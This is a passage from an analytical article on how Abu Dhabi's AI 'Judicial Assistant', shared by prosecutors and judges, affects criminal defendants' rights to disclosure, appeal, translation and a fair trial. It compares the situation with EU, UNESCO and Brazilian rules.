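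Lawyers in the common-law courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone, face higher expectations than ADJD's judges do. In 2023 the courts issued guidance that all parties and the court should know about any AI-generated content in a case. The guidance is non-binding, covers only civil cases and addresses parties and lawyers, not judges.

The data protection law doesn't help the shop assistant either. It gives people a right to information about automated decisions and a right to object to them, but the Oxford Institute reports that it covers only private entities and excludes data held by judicial authorities. Even without that exclusion, the right to object applies only to decisions made solely by automated processing, and ADJD could argue that this conviction doesn't qualify because a judge signed it. The orders that ADJD's software issues alone would fit the wording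 much better, but few people will want to challenge an order that ends a travel ban. According to Morgan Lewis, the law still lacked its implementing regulations in June, nearly five years after its adoption.

The national AI principles are closer to what a defendant needs. Guidelines from 2022 class a criminal conviction as a "critical" decision and recommend that systems used to inform important decisions make the main factors behind each one traceable. They also call for investigation and redress when AI causes harm. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2024, calls for transparency about how AI systems reach decisions and includes a commitment to international treaties and local laws. These principles are all voluntary, so a defence lawyer can quote them to a judge, but a court that ignores them has not broken the law.

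A defendant might still find out indirectly. If the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department published the list of case types that the tool handles, which would take almost no effort, any defendant charged with an offence on the list would know that the tool might have played a part.

### Whether he could see the recommendation

What a defendant can know and challenge depends on whether the platform's recommendation is part of the case file, part of the evidence, or a private working paper of the judge.

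ADJD has a reasonable argument for treating it as a working paper. In most legal systems, a defendant has no right to read a clerk's memo advising the judge, because judges need to test ideas in private. Abu Dhabi's 2024 law allows assistant judges to help prepare cases, and nobody expects their notes to go to the defence.

But an assistant judge doesn't usually advise the prosecutor too, and an assistant who tends to overlook something does so only in his or her own cases. If the software tends to overlook withdrawn confessions, it may do so in every file, and a defence lawyer who saw ten recommendations could notice the pattern. Judges would be slower to notice it, since each would first have to discover the omission.

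The defence could also argue from the evidence rules, since UAE criminal procedure has long barred judges from basing a judgment on evidence that nobody presented at the hearing. If the Judicial Assistant compared the camera recording with the shop's floor plan and concluded that the man could not have been looking for a light switch, it appears to have made a finding of fact that the defence had no chance to contest. If it only summarised documents already in the file, the argument fails. The defence can't tell which happened without seeing the output, so it would have to request the output without knowing whether the argument applies.

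Disclosure may also depend on the prosecution. Article 7 of the Criminal Procedures Law allows data and information about criminal offences to be disclosed only under procedures set by the Attorney General. Its heading suggests that it was meant mainly to protect victims' privacy, and it does not mention software. If it did cover the tool's output, the Attorney General, who heads one of the services that use the tool, would set the rules on who else may see that output.

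The question of who may read a recommendation matters only if ADJD stores it, so a court would first need to know that a copy exists.

### What he could raise on appeal

The shop assistant can appeal whether or not he knows about the software, and for many errors that is enough, because the appeal court can re-examine the facts. If the judgment relies on his confession and never mentions that he withdrew it, his lawyer can point to the page that records the withdrawal, and the court doesn't need to establish whether the software or the judge left it out. The omission is serious if he withdrew the confession because it was obtained through torture or degrading treatment, since Article 2 of the Criminal Procedures Law voids such evidence.

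A defendant can also check dates. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, ADJD has been working on software that would draft judgments in cases that end because the victim waives the complaint, the parties settle or the time limit for prosecution has passed. The time limit is five years for a misdemeanour, but investigative steps against the accused restart it. If a defendant allegedly committed a misdemeanour in June 2020, the limit would expire in June 2025, but if prosecutors questioned him in June 2022, it would run until June 2027. If the software attached somebody else's questioning to his file, the case could continue for two years after it should have expired, but he could prove the mistake once the judgment gave the date of the questioning.

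A sentence that is slightly too long is much harder to challenge. If the platform recommended two months too many because the defendant lives in company housing, the written reasons won't show it. To have any case, he would need to see the recommendation, and preferably the results for similar defendants.

The defendant's lawyer has one practical option, which is to raise the subject at trial. The lawyer could ask whether the court used the Judicial Assistant, request a copy of the output and argue that relying on it without disclosure violates the right of defence. Cassation courts in the UAE have long overturned judgments that fail to answer a defence argument that could have changed the result. A trial judge who ignored the request would therefore run some risk of being overturned, but could answer it in one sentence by writing that the decision rests on the evidence alone. The Oxford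 Institute of Technology and Justice found that, by March 2026, the UAE had reported no case in which a court formally reviewed an AI system used in criminal justice, so nobody knows how the Court of Cassation would respond. *ArabyAds v Gulrez* is of little use here because it concerned a law firm punished in another jurisdiction for its own unchecked work.

A defendant needs a lawyer to do all of this, and the law doesn't guarantee him one. Article 4 requires a defence lawyer, at the state's expense if necessary, only for someone facing the death penalty or life imprisonment. A person charged with a lesser felony can ask the court for a lawyer if he can't afford one. People charged with misdemeanours have no such right under the article. If ADJD sensibly started with common and simple offences, many of the first defendants whose cases go through the Judicial Assistant won't have a lawyer.

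Article 4 also covers only the trial, while prosecutors use the tool during the investigation. Some cases never reach trial because the law provides for plea bargaining and for criminal orders, which let prosecutors end certain minor cases with a penalty and no hearing. If the software rates the evidence as strong, prosecutors may offer a suspect a worse deal. If the suspect accepts it, no judgment will set out the reasons. Decisions to detain someone before trial also come early, and a successful appeal months later can't restore the time spent in custody.

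### When the prosecutor and the judge use one tool

Prosecutors and judges share the Judicial Assistant. This is less odd in the UAE than it would be elsewhere, because Article 5 of the Criminal Procedures Law defines the Public Prosecution as part of the judicial authority, but the prosecutor is still the defendant's opponent.

Equality of arms is the principle that each side in a trial must have a reasonable chance to present its case. A tool shared by the prosecution and the judge weakens it in two ways. The prosecution gets help that the defence doesn't, and the judge may mistake the tool's answer for independent support of its earlier answer to the prosecution.

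How much the second problem matters depends on how good the tool is and how carefully people check it. Suppose a prosecutor and a judge each read the whole file themselves and each overlook a withdrawn confession one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in 1% of files. Now suppose both start from the same software. The share of files in which the omission survives both of them is

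$$t \times (1 - p) \times (1 - j)$$

where *t* is the share of files in which the tool makes the omission, and *p* and *j* are the shares of those omissions that the prosecutor and the judge notice. If the tool also misses one confession in ten and each person notices half of its omissions, 2.5% get through, or two and a half times as many as without it. Each of them would have to notice about 68% to get back to 1%. If the tool misses only one in fifty, the figure is 0.5%, and the defendant is better off with the shared tool than with two unaided readers.

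The formula makes the shared tool look better than it is, because it assumes that the prosecutor and the judge miss omissions independently. Some omissions are hard for anyone to spot. If the judge missed every omission that the prosecutor missed, the 2.5% would become 5%.

ADJD and its supporters could point to separate access for judges and prosecutors, but ADJD has not said it provides this. Separate access would stop the prosecutor's notes from reaching the judge, which matters, but the same model given the same file would still tend to make the same mistake for both. Using a different model for judges would help more.

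The reply that ADJD has actually given, that judges decide independently, is documented only as a promise.

The right to appeal is documented in law, and it is the strongest of the replies for errors a reader can see. But ADJD's description refers to "criminal courts" without excluding the appeal circuits. If appeal judges also use the tool, that could create a third opportunity to mistake the same omission for agreement.

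Supporters could also argue that faster proceedings help defendants. This argument deserves more weight than critics of court AI usually give it, because a person held in custody and then acquitted cannot recover the time spent waiting. According to the Oxford Institute, ADJD's 2022 case-tracking programme already follows people held in pending cases and shows where the court needs to act urgently. That feature and the automatic lifting of arrest warrants are documented, but they belong to older systems. There is no evidence yet that the Judicial Assistant has got anyone out of detention sooner.

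The defence has access to some software. The federal justice ministry's assistant, Aisha, gives legal advice and drafts court applications. Abu Dhabi's Interactive Case Registration service identifies the type of lawsuit a user needs, the court that should hear it and the fee. Neither appears to analyse criminal case files. Al Bayan's list of the projects that ADJD's AI committee discussed on 30 June included tools for courts, prosecutors and notaries but none for defence lawyers.

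A good defence lawyer can also use a commercial language model, which may be as capable as whatever ADJD runs. The lawyer is more likely to be disadvantaged by limited access to material. ADJD has its own courts' judgments and the full file from the start, while the defence may get the file late, on paper, or with restrictions on uploading it. ADJD could remove much of this inequality by letting defence lawyers run the Judicial Assistant on their client's file, with one instruction changed so that it looks for everything that favours an acquittal. It could also give the judge this analysis by default, which would help defendants who have no lawyer.

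### Defendants who do not read Arabic

Most Abu Dhabi residents are foreigners, and many cannot read Arabic. If an accused person or a witness doesn't speak Arabic, Article 8 of the Criminal Procedures Law lets the police officer, prosecutor or judge use an approved interpreter or "any technical means" approved by the justice ministry or the local judicial authority. In Abu Dhabi, the local authority is ADJD, so it could approve machine translation for questioning suspects and then have its own software analyse the result.

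If the Judicial Assistant summarised machine-translated testimony, a translation error could carry over into the summary. Suppose a shop assistant suspected of stealing phones says in Malayalam that he "took the phones out", meaning out of their boxes for a stock check. The software translates this as "took the phones", the Judicial Assistant summarises it as an admission, and the judge reads it in fluent Arabic. A human interpreter could make the same mistake, but the law requires interpreters from outside bodies to swear to work honestly and sincerely, and a lawyer can ask an interpreter what the man said. A comparable safeguard for software would be to keep the audio and let the defence have it translated again, which would cost little.

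Article 8 covers what people say but does not mention translating the file or the judgment for the accused, who needs to read both to find errors in them. But since 2018 Abu Dhabi has required claimants in some civil and commercial cases to translate their documents into English for foreign defendants, and in 2019 it added Hindi to the languages of its labour-court forms. A defendant facing prison has at least as strong a claim to a translation as one being sued for a debt.

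AI could help defendants most by translating judgments. Current models translate long documents quickly and usually well, and a draft translation would cost ADJD very little. In a column for Emarat Al Youm on 30 July, the entrepreneur Mohammed Salem Al Ali wrote that the platform could translate judgments immediately and explain them to litigants in simple terms. ADJD's published descriptions of the Judicial Assistant include no such function, so he was probably describing what he hoped the finished platform would do. If ADJD built it, the translation would need to show the Arabic beside it and state which version is legally binding, because the deadline for an appeal would still apply if the translation was wrong.

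### How independent the courts are

The promise that a judge can reject any recommendation gives defendants more protection where judges are free to disagree with the authority that employs them. Most outside assessments of judges' independence in the UAE are critical, although few cover Abu Dhabi's courts separately.

The most thorough independent assessment of the UAE's courts is more than ten years old. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited in early 2014 and examined both the federal and local courts. She concluded in her 2015 report that the judicial system remained under the de facto control of the executive. She was particularly concerned about foreign judges, because the authorities can decline to renew their contracts. She also raised concerns about the quality of interpretation for people who don't speak Arabic. The law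 has changed considerably since then, including through Abu Dhabi's 2024 law on its judicial department, so her findings may not all still apply in 2026.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, says in its annual reports that the UAE's political leaders can review court rulings and that many judges are foreigners on short contracts. The World Justice Project, which surveys residents and legal experts, is more favourable. Its 2024 index ranked the UAE first in the Middle East and North Africa for the rule of law, but gave it much lower scores for fundamental rights than for order and security.

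The government answers, in its reports to the UN and elsewhere, that the constitution guarantees judicial independence. Under Article 94, judges are subject only to the law and their consciences, and Abu Dhabi's own law repeats the principle. These provisions don't settle the critics' complaint, which is about practice.

Much of the recent criticism concerns a federal court, which ADJD doesn't run. In July 2024 the state security chamber of the Abu Dhabi Federal Court of Appeal sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment in a mass trial of activists and other government critics. UN experts had condemned the prosecution. The state news agency reported that the court had respected all of the defendants' legal guarantees. Nothing indicates that this court uses the Judicial Assistant.

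Political pressure is unlikely in an ordinary theft case, because the government has no interest in whether one shop assistant goes to prison. But the department's wish for its flagship project to succeed could put pressure on the judge. A foreign judge whose contract is up for renewal may hesitate to reject more drafts than colleagues do. ADJD could reduce this worry by keeping individual rejection rates from anyone who decides on contracts or promotions.

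International law gives a defendant limited help. The UAE is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty behind much of the law on equality of arms. It has ratified the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which includes fair-trial guarantees, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Oxford Institute says Articles 16 and 40 of that convention, on privacy and fair trials, may be relevant to AI in court, so a 17-year-old defendant would have a somewhat stronger argument than an adult.

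### What UNESCO and the EU would require

UNESCO published guidelines on AI in courts in December 2025. Their 15 principles include transparency about when courts use AI, systems that outsiders can audit, human decision-making, and a way for affected people to contest the result. The guidelines are advisory. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the UAE had not made them binding on its judiciary by March 2026. ADJD has promised human supervision, which fits the principle of human decision-making well, but it has published nothing comparable on audits or on how a defendant could contest the tool's output.

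The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Its high-risk class includes any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. The Judicial Assistant would clearly fall into this class in Europe. Prosecutors' use of it could also be high-risk under a second category, which covers systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The high-risk class excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments, and may also exclude tools that only improve a text the judge has already finished.

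High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, meet standards for accuracy and data quality, and allow effective human oversight. The Act requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. In general, they must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, although special rules apply to law enforcement. Anyone harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. With those last two rights, the shop assistant could get answers to most of the questions he can't get answered in Abu Dhabi.

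The defendant couldn't yet rely on most of this in Paris either. The main duties for this class of system were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for many systems that were already in service. Abu Dhabi can therefore draw on stricter written rules from Europe, but there is no stricter European practice to copy yet.

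Courts have also set rules for themselves. In January, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2026) adopted an AI charter that requires its judges to stay in full control of proceedings. It warns that relying too much on AI could freeze the development of case law. Abu Dhabi seems to face the same risk, since a system that drafts from earlier rulings will rarely suggest that one of them was wrong. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is public guidance for judges, with sections on bias and data quality.

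Brazil's rules may be the most useful model. Judges there can use AI to support their work but remain responsible for the final decision, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* notes. The 2025 version of the rules lets judges decide whether to mention in a judgment that AI helped draft it, but the court's system must automatically record the use for monitoring and audits. This is weaker than a right to be told about the use of AI, but it guarantees that a record exists and would not require judges in Abu Dhabi to change how they write.

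### Supporters and critics

The platform's named supporters are mostly people responsible for it or close to the industry. In a post that Aletihad reproduced, Sheikh Mansour, ADJD's chairman, called it a step towards faster and more efficient justice. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in a note that the platform could improve access to justice and serve as a model for other countries. The firm also wrote that the UAE will have to address problems with data privacy, transparency and bias, and expects it to do so, but didn't say how.

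Al Ali makes the fullest case. In his column, he describes the AI as a judge's first assistant, one that never sleeps, and says the judge will keep both the judgment and the conscience behind it. He says the platform could go through thousands of precedents in minutes, match pieces of evidence and spot gaps in procedure. He predicts that mistakes such as a forgotten document or a wrongly calculated deadline would disappear. Software is good at deadlines, but language models overlook documents too, so "disappear" is much too strong. Al Ali founded a company that sells smart solutions, and he wrote the column two months before the tool went into operation.

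He also mentions his 2023 column, "The robot is present for the accused". The Judicial Assistant, by contrast, helps the prosecutor and the judge.

Critics who discuss this platform by name are hard to find. The concerns in published accounts come from general research on court AI or from unnamed experts. The lack of specific criticism is weak evidence that lawyers in Abu Dhabi are content, because UAE law makes it a crime to publish material online that ridicules state institutions or damages their reputation. A defence lawyer who appears before ADJD's courts every week has further reasons to be careful. In Taiwan, public criticism led the authorities to postpone a similar drafting tool before any judge had used it. ADJD is less likely to get such warnings from outside, so its own records of errors and complaints are more important.
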